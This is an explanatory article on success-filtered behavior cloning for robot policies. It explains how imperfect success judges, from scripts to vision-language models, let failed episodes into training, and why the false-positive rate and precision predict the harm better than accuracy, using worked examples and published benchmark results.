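# How false success labels affect robot policies trained by imitating their own accepted episodes

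## What is success-filtered behavior cloning, and who decides what counts as success?

Success-filtered behavior cloning is a way to improve a robot using its own practice. The robot's controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network that turns camera images into movements. The policy attempts a task many times, and each attempt is recorded as an episode, a sequence of observations and actions. A judge, which can be a short program, a neural network or a person watching, marks each episode as a success or a failure. Engineers then train the next policy to copy only the episodes marked as successes.

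Judges make mistakes. When a judge accepts a failed episode, that failure enters the training data as an example to follow.

### Learning by copying

Behavior cloning on its own needs no judge. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, and the recording yields pairs: what the robot observed at a given moment, and which action the person chose. Training is then ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that teaches a network to label photographs, with the action in place of the label. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, write the loss for one recorded moment as

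−log π(aₜ | oₜ, g)

Here oₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the recorded action, g is the goal (such as an instruction or a picture of the finished task), and π is the probability the policy gives that action. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset, which makes the recorded actions more probable.

The formula doesn't account for whether the action worked. That is tolerable with human demonstrations because, as *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) points out, imitation learning generally assumes that an expert produced all of them. The assumption no longer holds when the robot records its own attempts, because many of them fail, and the success filter is meant to restore it.

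### The loop

Collecting demonstrations takes operator time, so researchers would like the robot to supply most of the data itself. They start with a policy cloned from a modest set of demonstrations. In each round, a person or a program proposes a task that the scene allows, and the policy attempts it. The judge accepts or rejects each episode, and only accepted episodes join the training set. Engineers then retrain the policy on the enlarged set, usually with the original demonstrations mixed in, and use it to collect episodes in the next round.

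Mirchandani and colleagues call the simplest version "filtered behavior cloning". It uses a single round and a filter that keeps only successes. Other groups repeat the cycle, and *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025) reports five rounds.

A policy can improve by copying itself because the filter keeps only its successful episodes. A policy that succeeds four times in ten produces good and bad behavior from similar starting points, and training on only the good attempts makes them more frequent. Practice can also cover object positions that the demonstrations missed. But *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits of this method. A policy's own successes show it only what it can already do, and on long tasks it has few successes to collect. In the paper's simulated kitchens, fine-tuning on self-collected successes raised the average success rate on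 18 long tasks from 47.4% to 51.9%.

### SOAR, step by step

SOAR is a complete example of the loop on real robots. In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) ran it on five WidowX robots, which are inexpensive tabletop arms. Eight of the ten scenes involved picking up and placing objects, one had a drawer and one had a cloth. Plexiglass barriers kept objects from falling off the tables overnight.

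The starting policy was trained on BridgeData v2, an existing collection of robot recordings. The policy's goal is a picture of the state it should bring about, so SOAR needs a way to turn an instruction into a picture.

For each scene, the researchers listed tasks that the arm could physically do. A language model rewrote each task as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the green block is in the brown bowl. CogVLM, an open vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text), answered the question from a camera image. If the answer was no, the task was available. The system chose the available task it had tried least often.

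An image-editing model called SuSIE then took the instruction and the current camera image and generated a picture of the scene slightly further along in the task. The policy had 20 time steps to reach the pictured state before SuSIE generated the next picture, and each episode used five pictures. Nobody reset the table between episodes, so the next task began with the objects wherever they had ended up.

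CogVLM judged the episode by answering the same sort of question about its final frame. Zhou and colleagues retrained the policy only on episodes that passed, together with the original BridgeData recordings. When they trained a policy for a single scene, they sampled the robot's own data at ten times its share of the training data, so each accepted episode had considerable influence on the policy.

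SOAR differs from plain copying by retraining the policy with hindsight goals, meaning that the goal image is a later frame from the same episode. The judge's verdict determines whether an episode enters the data, but neither the verdict nor the instruction appears in the loss. An arm that failed to put the block in the bowl still reached the later frame, so a wrong acceptance does less harm than it would to a policy that learns directly from instructions.

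After about 120 robot-hours of practice, average success across the ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%. Each scene had its own policy, tested on two to four skills. Zhou and colleagues also trained one policy on the data from all ten scenes and tested it on six tasks in three of them. It succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the single-scene policies and 33% before any practice. Their released dataset, which includes practice in further scenes, holds 30,582 episodes, of which CogVLM accepted 10,018.

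Those are large gains, even though the researchers' own hand check found that more than a third of the episodes the judge accepted were failures. The experiment cannot show how much those failures limited the gains, because Zhou and colleagues compared the improved policy with its starting point and with other training methods, but never ran the loop with correct labels.

### Before and after SOAR

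Google DeepMind had used the same pattern a year earlier in *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), which trained one large network on data from many robot arms, using 36 real robots in all. For each new task, the team collected 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, fine-tuned the network on them, let it gather many more episodes by itself, and trained the next version on all the data. They demonstrated one round of this process.

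RoboCat's filter is looser than SOAR's. Its goals are also images, and it could train on any episode, failed or not, using that episode's own last frame as the goal. Only accepted episodes could also be trained with the last frame of a different successful episode of the same task as the goal.

*Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent system closer to plain success-filtered behavior cloning. It began with ten human demonstrations per task. A simple policy adapted a demonstrated movement to the objects' current positions, and a vision-language model chose the tasks and judged the outcomes. In about 26 hours the robot made 1,946 attempts and succeeded in 1,085. After every 500 attempts, the researchers trained neural policies on the accepted episodes gathered so far, and on most of the six tasks these policies eventually succeeded almost every time. The neural policies imitated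 the simple policy's accepted episodes rather than their own.

Mirchandani and colleagues tested several variants of this loop on seven simulated and real tasks, with more than 10,000 real-world trials, and saw gains of only about 10%. Collecting more human demonstrations often helped more.

### Four kinds of judge

Mirchandani and colleagues note that a success detector can be a script, a learned model or a human labeler. Vision-language models are also learned, but they have become common enough, and differ enough from purpose-built classifiers, to count as a separate category.

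A script can decide what counts as success. In a simulator, it can read the exact position of every object, so it can apply the task's definition exactly. The filtered behavior cloning baseline in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) runs the policy for 30 episodes per task and copies the ones that pass the simulator's own success check. A script on a real robot has only sensor readings. Mirchandani and colleagues found that simple color thresholds were enough to detect whether an oven mitt was hanging on its hook, but rules about shape and area were not enough for folding a sock.

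**Trained classifiers.** A classifier is a network that learns to distinguish success from failure using labeled examples of particular tasks. For RoboCat, crowd workers watched episodes and marked the moment from which the task was solved, if there was one. The resulting classifier labels camera images from any moment as solved or not solved. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead trained a network to predict how many steps remain until the goal, and they count an episode as a success when the prediction falls close to zero. They found this more reliable than training the network to predict success or failure directly.

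**Vision-language models** can judge success from a written question, without examples of the task, but they rely entirely on the images that engineers supply. SOAR gave its model only the last frame. Tether gave its model images from before and after the attempt, taken by three cameras, one of them on the wrist. Neither set of images shows what happened during the attempt.

A person can judge success by watching the whole episode and walking around the table to check the result. This takes attention, and much recent work tries to reduce how much is needed. In the real-robot experiments in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), for instance, a vision-language model replaced an operator who had signaled success with a key press.

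One project can use several of these judges. *InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to choose the episodes for retraining, while a person scored the final tests on the real robot and the simulator's state determined success in the simulated ones. This separation is sensible, because a judge's mistakes can go unnoticed if it also grades the final test. Researchers usually measure the other judges against human verdicts, but those can be uncertain too. Some of the half-folded socks, for example, were hard to label by hand.

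### Counting the mistakes

A judge can be wrong in two ways, and the usual terms for these errors come from medical and statistical testing. Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts and 40 truly succeed, so its success rate p is 40%. A judge sorts the attempts as follows.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode truly succeeded | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
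| Episode truly failed | 12 (false positives) | 48 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Each rate below divides one part of the table by another, and most confusion about judges comes from mixing up the denominators.

- **Recall** (r) is the share of true successes that the judge accepts: 36 of 40, or 90%.
- **False-positive rate** (f) is the share of failures that the judge accepts: 12 of 60, or 20%.
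- **Precision** is the share of accepted episodes that truly succeeded: 36 of 48, or 75%.
- **Contamination** is the rest of the accepted pile, the failures in it: 12 of 48, or 25%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that are right: 36 plus 48 out of 100, or 84%.

The same 12 false positives produce both the 20% and the 25%. The 20% is the false-positive rate, the share of failed episodes that the judge accepts. The 25% is the share of accepted episodes, which the next policy will train on, that are actually failures. Checking the accepted episodes by hand is enough to measure the 25%, and therefore precision, but the false-positive rate also requires a count of the rejected failures.

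### Why this is not reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also improves a policy from its own attempts, and papers on self-improving robots often discuss the two together. They differ in what a verdict does to the training. Filtering multiplies the behavior cloning loss of a whole episode by J, which is 1 if the judge accepted the episode and 0 if it did not:

−J · log π(aₜ | oₜ, g)

Every action in an accepted episode counts equally in training, including a fumbled grasp that the robot later recovered from. Rejected episodes contribute nothing, so the policy gets no signal to avoid the actions in them. Those actions become less likely only to the extent that training makes the copied actions more likely.

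Ghasemipour and colleagues use REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning rule, which puts a graded quantity where J stood:

−c · Rₜ · log π(aₜ | oₜ, g)

The constant c sets the size of the update. The return Rₜ is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is the decrease in the predicted number of steps to the goal. If the robot drops the peg it was about to insert, the predicted number of steps rises sharply and the reward for that step is negative. A negative return flips the sign of the update, so training makes the action less probable. Training can therefore make one action in an episode more probable and another less probable, which is impossible with a single label for the whole episode.

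Some methods fall between the two. *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), a robotics company's report on training with real-world experience, introduces one called RECAP. According to *ExToken* (2026), RECAP first trains a second network to estimate how much better or worse than expected each action was. The policy then trains by supervised learning on both good and bad episodes, with a marker on each action to distinguish the two. Failed episodes stay in the data, labeled as failures, whereas a success filter would discard them.

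## Why does the false-positive rate matter more than overall accuracy?

When a policy rarely succeeds, a judge can reach high accuracy mostly by rejecting failures. But the policy trains only on the episodes the judge accepts, and most of those can still be failures.

### One round of filtering

With a success rate p, a recall r and a false-positive rate f, accepted successes make up rp of all episodes, and accepted failures make up f(1 − p). Adding the two gives the share of episodes that the judge accepts:

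A = rp + f(1 − p)

Dividing the accepted successes by this total gives the precision:

precision = rp / A

In the earlier example of 100 attempts, p = 0.4, r = 0.9 and f = 0.2, so this is 0.36 / 0.48, or 75%, which matches the count of episodes.

Suppose training produced a policy that reproduced the accepted episodes, including the failures, in the same proportions. Its success rate would equal the precision. In the example, one round of training would raise the policy's success rate from 40% to 75%, while correct labels would have raised it to 100%.

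Real policies depart from this idealisation, partly because a network doesn't copy successes and failures equally well, and partly because of luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that an exact imitator of a policy's true successes repeats the actions in them but not the luck that helped some of them succeed. In one example, a policy picks equally often between two actions, one of which works 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Correct labels give a precision of 100%, yet imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Precision is useful for comparing judges, but not for predicting how often the next policy will succeed.

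The identity holds exactly when nobody trains anything and a system keeps making attempts until the judge accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with language models that answer questions and others that check the answers. It defines the gain from checking as the checker's precision minus the answering model's own success rate. Across 144 pairings, this figure predicted the measured improvement, and the match was closer with ten tries than with three. Larger checkers were more accurate and rejected fewer correct answers, but their false-positive rates changed erratically and often rose.

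### The odds form

The same result is easier to reason with as odds, meaning the number of successes per failure. Dividing accepted successes by accepted failures gives

rp / f(1 − p) = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

The new odds of success are the old odds times r/f. In the example, the old odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and r/f is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so the new odds are 3, or three successes for each failure. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives this formula from Bayes' rule for any checker of unreliable work, and *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for robot policies. Aksu's version requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. Judges that accept some types of failure more than others need a separate treatment.

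The false-positive rate f usually matters more than the recall r because a reasonable judge has a large r and a small f, so a change of a few percentage points in f affects the ratio r/f much more than the same change in r. For a policy with a success rate of p = 0.2 and a judge with r = 0.9 and f = 0.15, precision is 60%. Raising r by five points increases precision to 61%, while lowering f by five points increases it to 69%. Even perfect recall would multiply the odds that an accepted episode is a success by only 1.11, whereas lowering f to 0 would make every accepted episode a success.

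### Three judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts, of which 20 succeed and 80 fail. Three judges could label them as follows.

| Judge | r | f | Successes kept | Failures kept | Total kept | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% | 86% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 71% | 86% |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.15 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 60% | 86% |

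Each judge makes 14 mistakes. The strict judge's mistakes are all discarded successes, while the lenient judge discarded only two successes but accepted 12 failures. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but in training, a discarded success is a lost example, while an accepted failure is a bad example that the next policy will copy.

The judge's 86% accuracy is also only six percentage points higher than the 80% it would score on this policy by rejecting every episode, which would produce no training data.

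The strict judge isn't necessarily the best choice, because it keeps only six episodes per hundred attempts. Collecting 30 episodes takes 500 attempts with the strict judge and 100 with the lenient one. How strict a judge should be depends on how much time and money the extra attempts take.

### What training experiments found

The cleanest comparison of false positives and false negatives comes from computer programs, not robots. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on its own accepted solutions to programming problems, which is success-filtered behavior cloning with programs instead of episodes. They kept the training set at 944 programs and varied only the checker's errors. When they discarded three quarters of the correct programs for every problem and filled the places from the rest, the success rate on new problems changed by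 0.03 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they replaced a quarter of the set with incorrect programs, the rate fell by 1.58 points.

A further experiment varied precision directly, using training sets of 1,300 programs. The starting model solved 20.4% of new problems. Training on entirely correct programs added 7.39 percentage points, training on sets that were half correct added 3.59, and training on sets that were one-quarter correct added 1.89. The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision, although even the fully correct set left the model at about 28%, far below the idealised 100%.

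Missed successes looked harmless because the researchers held the size of the training set constant and had plenty of spare correct programs. A robot has to practise longer to replace its discarded successes, so missed successes matter more in robotics than this result suggests. The finding that accepted failures do more harm than missed successes is also specific to filtering. When Zhou, Jiang and colleagues replaced the filter with reinforcement learning, missed successes seemed to do more harm, because the training pushed the model away from correct programs instead of just leaving them out. The difference on new problems was too uncertain to settle the matter.

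Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, using an agent that moves through a simulated house. The agent picked up objects at random, and a vision-language model named the object in the final image of each episode. The team turned each name into an instruction, such as "Lift a car", and retrained the agent on these episodes by behavior cloning. A wrong name acts like a false positive because an episode in which the agent lifted a plane can be labeled as a successful attempt to lift a car.

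One experiment compared two ways of prompting the model that labels episodes. With no examples in the prompt, the model named the object correctly 54.7% of the time, and the agent trained on its labels succeeded on 64.4% of tests. With 32 examples, the model was right 77.2% of the time, but the agent succeeded on only 52.9% of tests. Without examples, the model's mistakes were often words that matched none of the ten objects, and these had little effect on the agent. With examples, the model tended to guess another of the ten objects when it was wrong, so a smaller share of the episodes labeled "Lift a car" showed the agent lifting a car.

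Across the ten objects and four sets of labels, the team estimated that precision had nearly ten times the effect of accuracy on the agent's success. That estimate rests on 40 data points from one simple task. The team also raised the success rate of the agent trained on the more accurate set from 52.9% to 78.6% by discarding the half of the labels in which the model had least confidence.

The evidence for robot arms is thinner. Guan and colleagues ran a filtering loop in simulation, where an arm stacked cubes or placed them in a tray and a vision-language model judged which attempts to learn from. They tested eight combinations of judge, task and camera view, each with a control loop that randomly shuffled the judge's mistakes among the episodes. They measured how many more failures the unshuffled mistakes caused, counting only the kinds of failure they had identified beforehand as the judge's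 likely weak points. The number of extra failures had a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's false-positive rate on a fixed set of images and −0.34 with its accuracy.

Both correlations are in the expected direction, and the one for the false-positive rate is stronger. This evidence is only suggestive, because the eight settings are closely related, the team chose the analysis after seeing earlier results, and they did not test whether the difference between the correlations is real. The comparison also measures only the harm that depends on which episodes were misjudged, not all the harm from accepting failures. The odds form, which divides the judge's acceptance rate for those failures by its acceptance rate for successes, correlated with the damage at 0.41, which is weaker than the false-positive rate alone.

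### Weak policies

A judge's errors do the most damage when the policy is poor. Suppose a judge keeps 90% of successes (r = 0.9) and 10% of failures (f = 0.1), and the policy succeeds 5% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the judge keeps 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. The 140 kept episodes have a precision of 32%, so about two thirds of the training data consists of failures.

This judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures, so its accuracy is 90% however often the policy succeeds, but its precision varies greatly with the policy's success rate.

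| Policy's success rate | Accuracy | Precision | Highest f that would give 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 0.025 |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.011 |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 0.005 |

The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results are false alarms even with a good test. This is a problem for robots because a policy is usually weakest in the first round, when it most needs good data. As the last column shows, if a policy succeeds 5% of the time, a judge with a recall of 0.9 can accept only about one in 200 failures if it is to keep nine successes for every failure.

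The sock-folding script that Mirchandani and colleagues gave up on had false-positive and false-negative rates of around 20%. At those rates, 80% of the kept episodes would be real successes if the policy succeeded half the time, but only 50% would be if it succeeded a fifth of the time.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested a filter that was close to the worst possible. Their language model also wrote complete video games, and a lenient check tested only whether the game engine could open the project and quit. The check accepted 887 of 888 games, but only 73 of those passed a stricter test for errors at launch. The lenient check had perfect recall and a false-positive rate of almost 1, so r/f was about 1 and precision was 8.2%, no better than the share of good games in the unfiltered output. After the model trained on games that passed the lenient check, 8.6% of its games of new kinds launched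 without errors, compared with 8.8% before. Training on the same number of games that passed the stricter test raised the rate to 13.6%.

### Hard starting positions

A policy's success rate also varies with where the objects start. Suppose the policy from before succeeds 80% of the time when a block sits in the open and 10% when it's against the edge of the tray. The same judge, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, labels 100 attempts from each position.

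| Starting position | Successes kept | Failures kept | Total kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 72 | 2 | 74 | 97% |
| Against the edge | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |
| Both together | 81 | 11 | 92 | 88% |

Nine of the 11 accepted failures come from the edge, which accounts for only a fifth of the kept episodes. The overall precision of 88% hides this because it combines blocks at the edge with blocks in the open, where few of the accepted episodes are failures. These failures are concentrated where the policy most needs to improve, and there are few good examples there to outweigh them. Someone checking a random handful of accepted episodes would mostly see blocks in the open and conclude that the judge was doing well.

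This problem is worse when there are few attempts. If the robot tries the edge position only ten times, there is a 14% chance that the judge accepts none of the attempts and a further 25% chance that it accepts only failures. In the second case, all of the next policy's new examples for that position are failures.

Part of this problem arises even when the labels are correct. *DreamVLA* (2026), which trains humanoid robots on an expert controller's successful attempts, warns that keeping only successes changes the mix of training data because difficult scenes may contribute fewer accepted episodes. The project therefore records how many episodes it attempted and kept, and which scenes they cover. False positives make the problem worse because the few accepted episodes from a difficult scene are also the most likely to be mislabeled.

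The table assumes that the judge is equally good in both positions, which is optimistic. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of imperfect checkers, lets both r and f differ from task to task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy checkers in reinforcement learning, reports one that wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If recall at the edge also fell to 0.51, precision there would drop from 50% to 36%, even if the false-positive rate stayed the same. Those figures come from language models, and robot judges may behave differently, but a single r and f for a whole task may not hold in every position.

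### When accuracy is good enough

Accuracy is an adequate guide when the policy succeeds about half the time and the judge makes both kinds of mistake at similar rates. At p = 0.5, precision simplifies to r / (r + f). If the two error rates are also equal (r = 1 − f), precision equals accuracy, which is why both are 90% in the second row of the table of policies.

Two judges with the same accuracy can accept very different numbers of false successes. When half of a policy's episodes succeed, a judge that accepts 60% of the successes and none of the failures is 80% accurate, and so is a judge that accepts all of the successes and 40% of the failures. But the first judge has a precision of 100%, and the second has a precision of 71%, meaning that 29% of the episodes it accepts are failures. Accuracy also becomes less informative as the policy improves. When a policy succeeds 95% of the time,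 a judge that accepts every episode is 95% accurate, even though its false-positive rate is 100%.

For the idealised policy, even a poor judge is better than none if f is below r. A is a weighted average of r and f, so r then exceeds A, which makes precision higher than p. The improvement may be small. With r = 0.5 and f = 0.4, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would reach only 24%. If f equals r, filtering doesn't improve the policy, and if f is higher than r, filtering makes it worse.

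Russo reaches the same condition without assuming that the copy reproduces whole episodes. He gives a formula for how much a policy gains at a single decision when the success labels are imperfect. If the judge's errors are random, this gain is p(r − f) / A times the gain from correct labels, where p is now the chance of succeeding from that point on. This fraction is positive whenever r is greater than f. At p = 0.2, it is 100% for the strict judge, 64% for the middling one and 50% for the lenient one, although all three have 86% accuracy.

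Reinforcement learning has a similar result. In the model that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses, wrong answers die out if r − f is positive, persist if it is zero and spread if it is negative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this on code, using automatic tests that accepted too many wrong programs but still favored correct ones on average. In all three families of models, training did not amplify the wrong programs that the tests accepted. However, a judge whose f is well below its r overall may still accept one type of failure almost every time.

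## How many false successes do current judges let through?

In published tests, even fairly good judges have accepted about 10% to 60% of failed episodes, depending on the judge, the robot and the type of failure. Few tests report this rate directly. Many report only accuracy or balanced accuracy, and some check only the accepted episodes, which gives precision instead.

### Scripts and small classifiers

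Mirchandani and colleagues' script for judging sock folding had false positive and false negative rates of around 20%, so they trained a small neural network to replace it, using the last five images of each episode. The training set had 301 successes and 438 failures. It combined human demonstrations, all successful, with robot attempts that the researchers labeled by hand.

The network was wrong on about 15% of the validation episodes. That is a lower error rate than the script's, but the network may not have produced fewer false positives, because the error rate also counts rejected successes. If every mistake was a rejected success, the network accepted no failures. If every mistake was an accepted failure, and the validation episodes had the same mix of successes and failures as the training set, it accepted a quarter of all failures, a larger share than the script did.

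The same team's scripts made almost no mistakes on three other tasks: hanging an oven mitt, hanging a roll of tape and putting a nut on a peg. In each task, the object has to end up in one fixed place. The script checks the color of the pixels there and requires the gripper to have been open for five steps.

A robot's own sensors can be a much weaker basis for judging success. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) simulated a two-armed robot on two tasks, transferring a cube and inserting a peg into a socket. A scripted controller moved the arms, and small random changes to the objects' position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. A simple check flagged successes using only the arms' sensor readings, while the simulator's record of where the object ended up gave the true outcome.

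For each task, Bedi kept 500 episodes that the success check had accepted. Of these, 238 cube transfers (47.6%) and 159 peg insertions (31.8%) had failed. These percentages, which Bedi calls false-success rates, measure contamination, the share of accepted episodes that failed. The check's precision was therefore 52% on the cube and 68% on the peg. Readers can't calculate its false-positive rate from the study because Bedi kept no rejected episodes.

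Bedi then trained two more judges to find the failures among the flagged episodes. One used the speeds of the arm joints, and the other used the object's position and size in the final camera image. The last column below shows their results applied to all 500 flagged episodes.

| Task | Evidence | False successes caught | True successes kept | Precision after the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
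| Cube | Joint speeds | 97.2% | 97.5% | 97% |
| Cube | Camera image | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99% |
| Peg | Joint speeds | 64.6% | 81.4% | 83% |
| Peg | Camera image | 93.8% | 99.0% | 97% |

The joint-speed results are optimistic. Failed cube transfers changed the load on the arm, which slightly altered its movement. In the first 100 steps, the speed measure averaged 0.8598 in true successes and 0.8608 in false ones. The judge could use such a small difference only because the simulator had no sensor noise and produced almost identical movements each time. Bedi expects sensor noise on a real robot to hide this difference.

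In the peg task, the scripted controller steered toward the peg's true position, so the arm's path showed how far the peg had shifted. A learned policy has to find the peg from camera images, so its arm would follow a different path. The camera results probably overstate the judge's accuracy too, since the judge found the object by its color in clean simulated images. Bedi tested each judge on 150 episodes from a single random seed.

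### Vision-language models checked against people

CogVLM, the judge in SOAR, recognized essentially every success but also accepted about a third of the failures. Zhou and colleagues labeled 546 episodes by hand and found that CogVLM was right on 78.87% of them, with a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1.0. They don't report its false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from these numbers. With a recall of 1.0, every error is an accepted failure, so accepted failures made up 21% of all episodes. They were also 37% of the accepted episodes, so true successes were 36% of all episodes and failures were 64%. The false-positive rate f is therefore 21 / 64 = 0.33.

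That figure may be too high for SOAR as a whole, because CogVLM accepted about 57% of episodes in the sample but only 33% in the full dataset. A judge with f = 0.33 would accept 33% of episodes even if every one had failed. If precision was 0.63 and recall was perfect across the full dataset, as in the sample, the robots succeeded about 21% of the time and f was 0.15.

One smaller trial also suggests that f varied. A different policy spent two hours practising putting a mushroom in a bowl, and CogVLM accepted 13.9% of its attempts. The share of episodes that a judge accepts lies between f and r, so f was at most 13.9% there, assuming that CogVLM was more likely to accept a success than a failure.

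A more recent paper, *OSCAR* (2026), describes a model that generates videos of robots at work, with GPT-5 judging whether the robot in each video succeeds. In a test of this judge, GPT-5 received the instruction and 32 frames from each of 100 real recordings, half of them successes. It accepted five of the 50 failures (a false-positive rate of 0.10) and 33 of the 50 successes (a recall of 0.66), so it agreed with the human label on 78 recordings.

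The test set was half successes, and precision on it was 33 / 38, or 87%. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, the same error rates would give a precision of 62%. That estimate is uncertain because there were only five false positives. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate f runs from about 4% to 21%, which would put precision for that policy between 44% and 79%.

### What balanced accuracy hides

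Most comparisons of robot judges use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes that the judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects:

B = (r + 1 − f) / 2

A judge that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever fraction of the test episodes are successes, so balanced accuracy is a fairer measure than ordinary accuracy when the test set is lopsided. But balanced accuracy B determines only the difference between r and f (r − f = 2B − 1), whereas precision depends on the ratio r/f.

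A balanced accuracy of 0.77, for example, means that r − f is 0.54. One judge could have r = 0.9 and f = 0.36, and another r = 0.64 and f = 0.10. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and 200 succeed. The judge with r = 0.9 accepts 180 successes and 288 failures, a precision of 38%. The judge with r = 0.64 accepts 128 successes and 80 failures, a precision of 62%. A balanced accuracy of 0.77 is possible with any f from 0 to 0.46, which gives this policy's accepted episodes a precision between 100% and 35%.

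The judges with known error rates show the same problem.

| Judge | r | f | Balanced accuracy | Precision if the policy succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM, hand-labeled SOAR sample | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 43% |
| Sock-folding script | about 0.8 | about 0.2 | 0.80 | 50% |
| GPT-5, real recordings | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 62% |

Ranking these judges by balanced accuracy gives the opposite order from ranking them by precision. The researchers tested them on different robots and tasks, so the table doesn't prove that GPT-5 is the best filter of the three, but it does show that someone choosing a filter by balanced accuracy could easily choose the wrong one.

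### FailBench

The figure of 0.77 comes from *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), the broadest comparison of judges so far. It tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Of the 1,176 failures, three quarters happened naturally and the rest were staged or constructed. Each model received the instruction and images of the attempt and had to judge whether the attempt succeeded.

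Two general-purpose models had the best average balanced accuracy, Gemini 3 Flash at 0.77 and the open model Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. These averages cover 13 of the subsets, and scores vary widely from one subset to another. The table gives seven examples.

| Subset | Attempts | What the robots were doing | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | 60 | Tasks with staged errors in grasping, angle or position | 0.90 | 0.95 |
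| PhAIL | 80 | Moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| UR5Fail | 139 | Picking, placing and pushing objects on a table | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| RoboArena | 100 | Varied tasks, set and scored by several laboratories | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ArmnetBench | 300 | Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding with cheap arms | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RH20T | 300 | Many different skills under human remote control | 0.60 | 0.71 |
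| REASSEMBLE | 124 | Assembling and disassembling small parts | 0.60 | 0.58 |

On PhAIL, 61 of the 67 failures were timeouts. On REASSEMBLE, the outcome can depend on whether a small part is properly seated, and no model scored above 0.60. A judge's score on one laboratory's recordings is therefore weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere. Navasardyan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-4o scored 0.89 on a single set of recordings, but it averaged 0.69 on FailBench.

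Five of the 13 models were built specifically to judge robot attempts. Their average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, lower than those of every general-purpose model except the smallest. Each also scored below the general model it was fine-tuned from, although for two the gap was 0.003 or less. One of the five, Guardian, scored higher than its parent model on the two subsets that came from its developers, but lower on average across the other 11.

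The published accuracy of RoboFAC-7B, a specialist judge, can mislead. Its developers reported 80.6%, but about 80% of their test episodes were failures, so a judge that rejected every episode would have scored about the same. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes. Its false-positive rate on that sample was zero, but it would be useless as a filter because it rejects nearly all the good episodes.

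Only one FailBench subset, REFLECT, gives a direct false-positive rate for all 13 models. It consists of 30 failed scripted kitchen episodes, so f is the share that a judge accepts. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 60% of them, GPT-4o 47% and Gemma-4-31B 27%. RoboReward-8B, another specialist, accepted all 30. These figures are rough, since Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 43% in a second run, a difference of five episodes. Even so, the model with the best average score can accept around half of the failures in an unfavorable setting.

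Cropping the video raised Gemini 3 Flash's average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. The model first chose the part of the image that would show whether the task had succeeded, then judged the cropped video. On REFLECT, however, cropping raised the share of accepted failures from 43% to 50%, a difference of two episodes. A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single judge in that comparison, and cost about three times as much.

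### Newer models

FailBench did not include the newest general-purpose models. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested several of them alongside a new open judge, also called RoboJev, that was trained on 52,598 labeled episodes. One test used 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appeared in the judge's training data. The other used 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups that were not in its training data. The table gives balanced accuracy.

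| Judge | SO-101 attempts | Unseen laboratories and setups |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's parent model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
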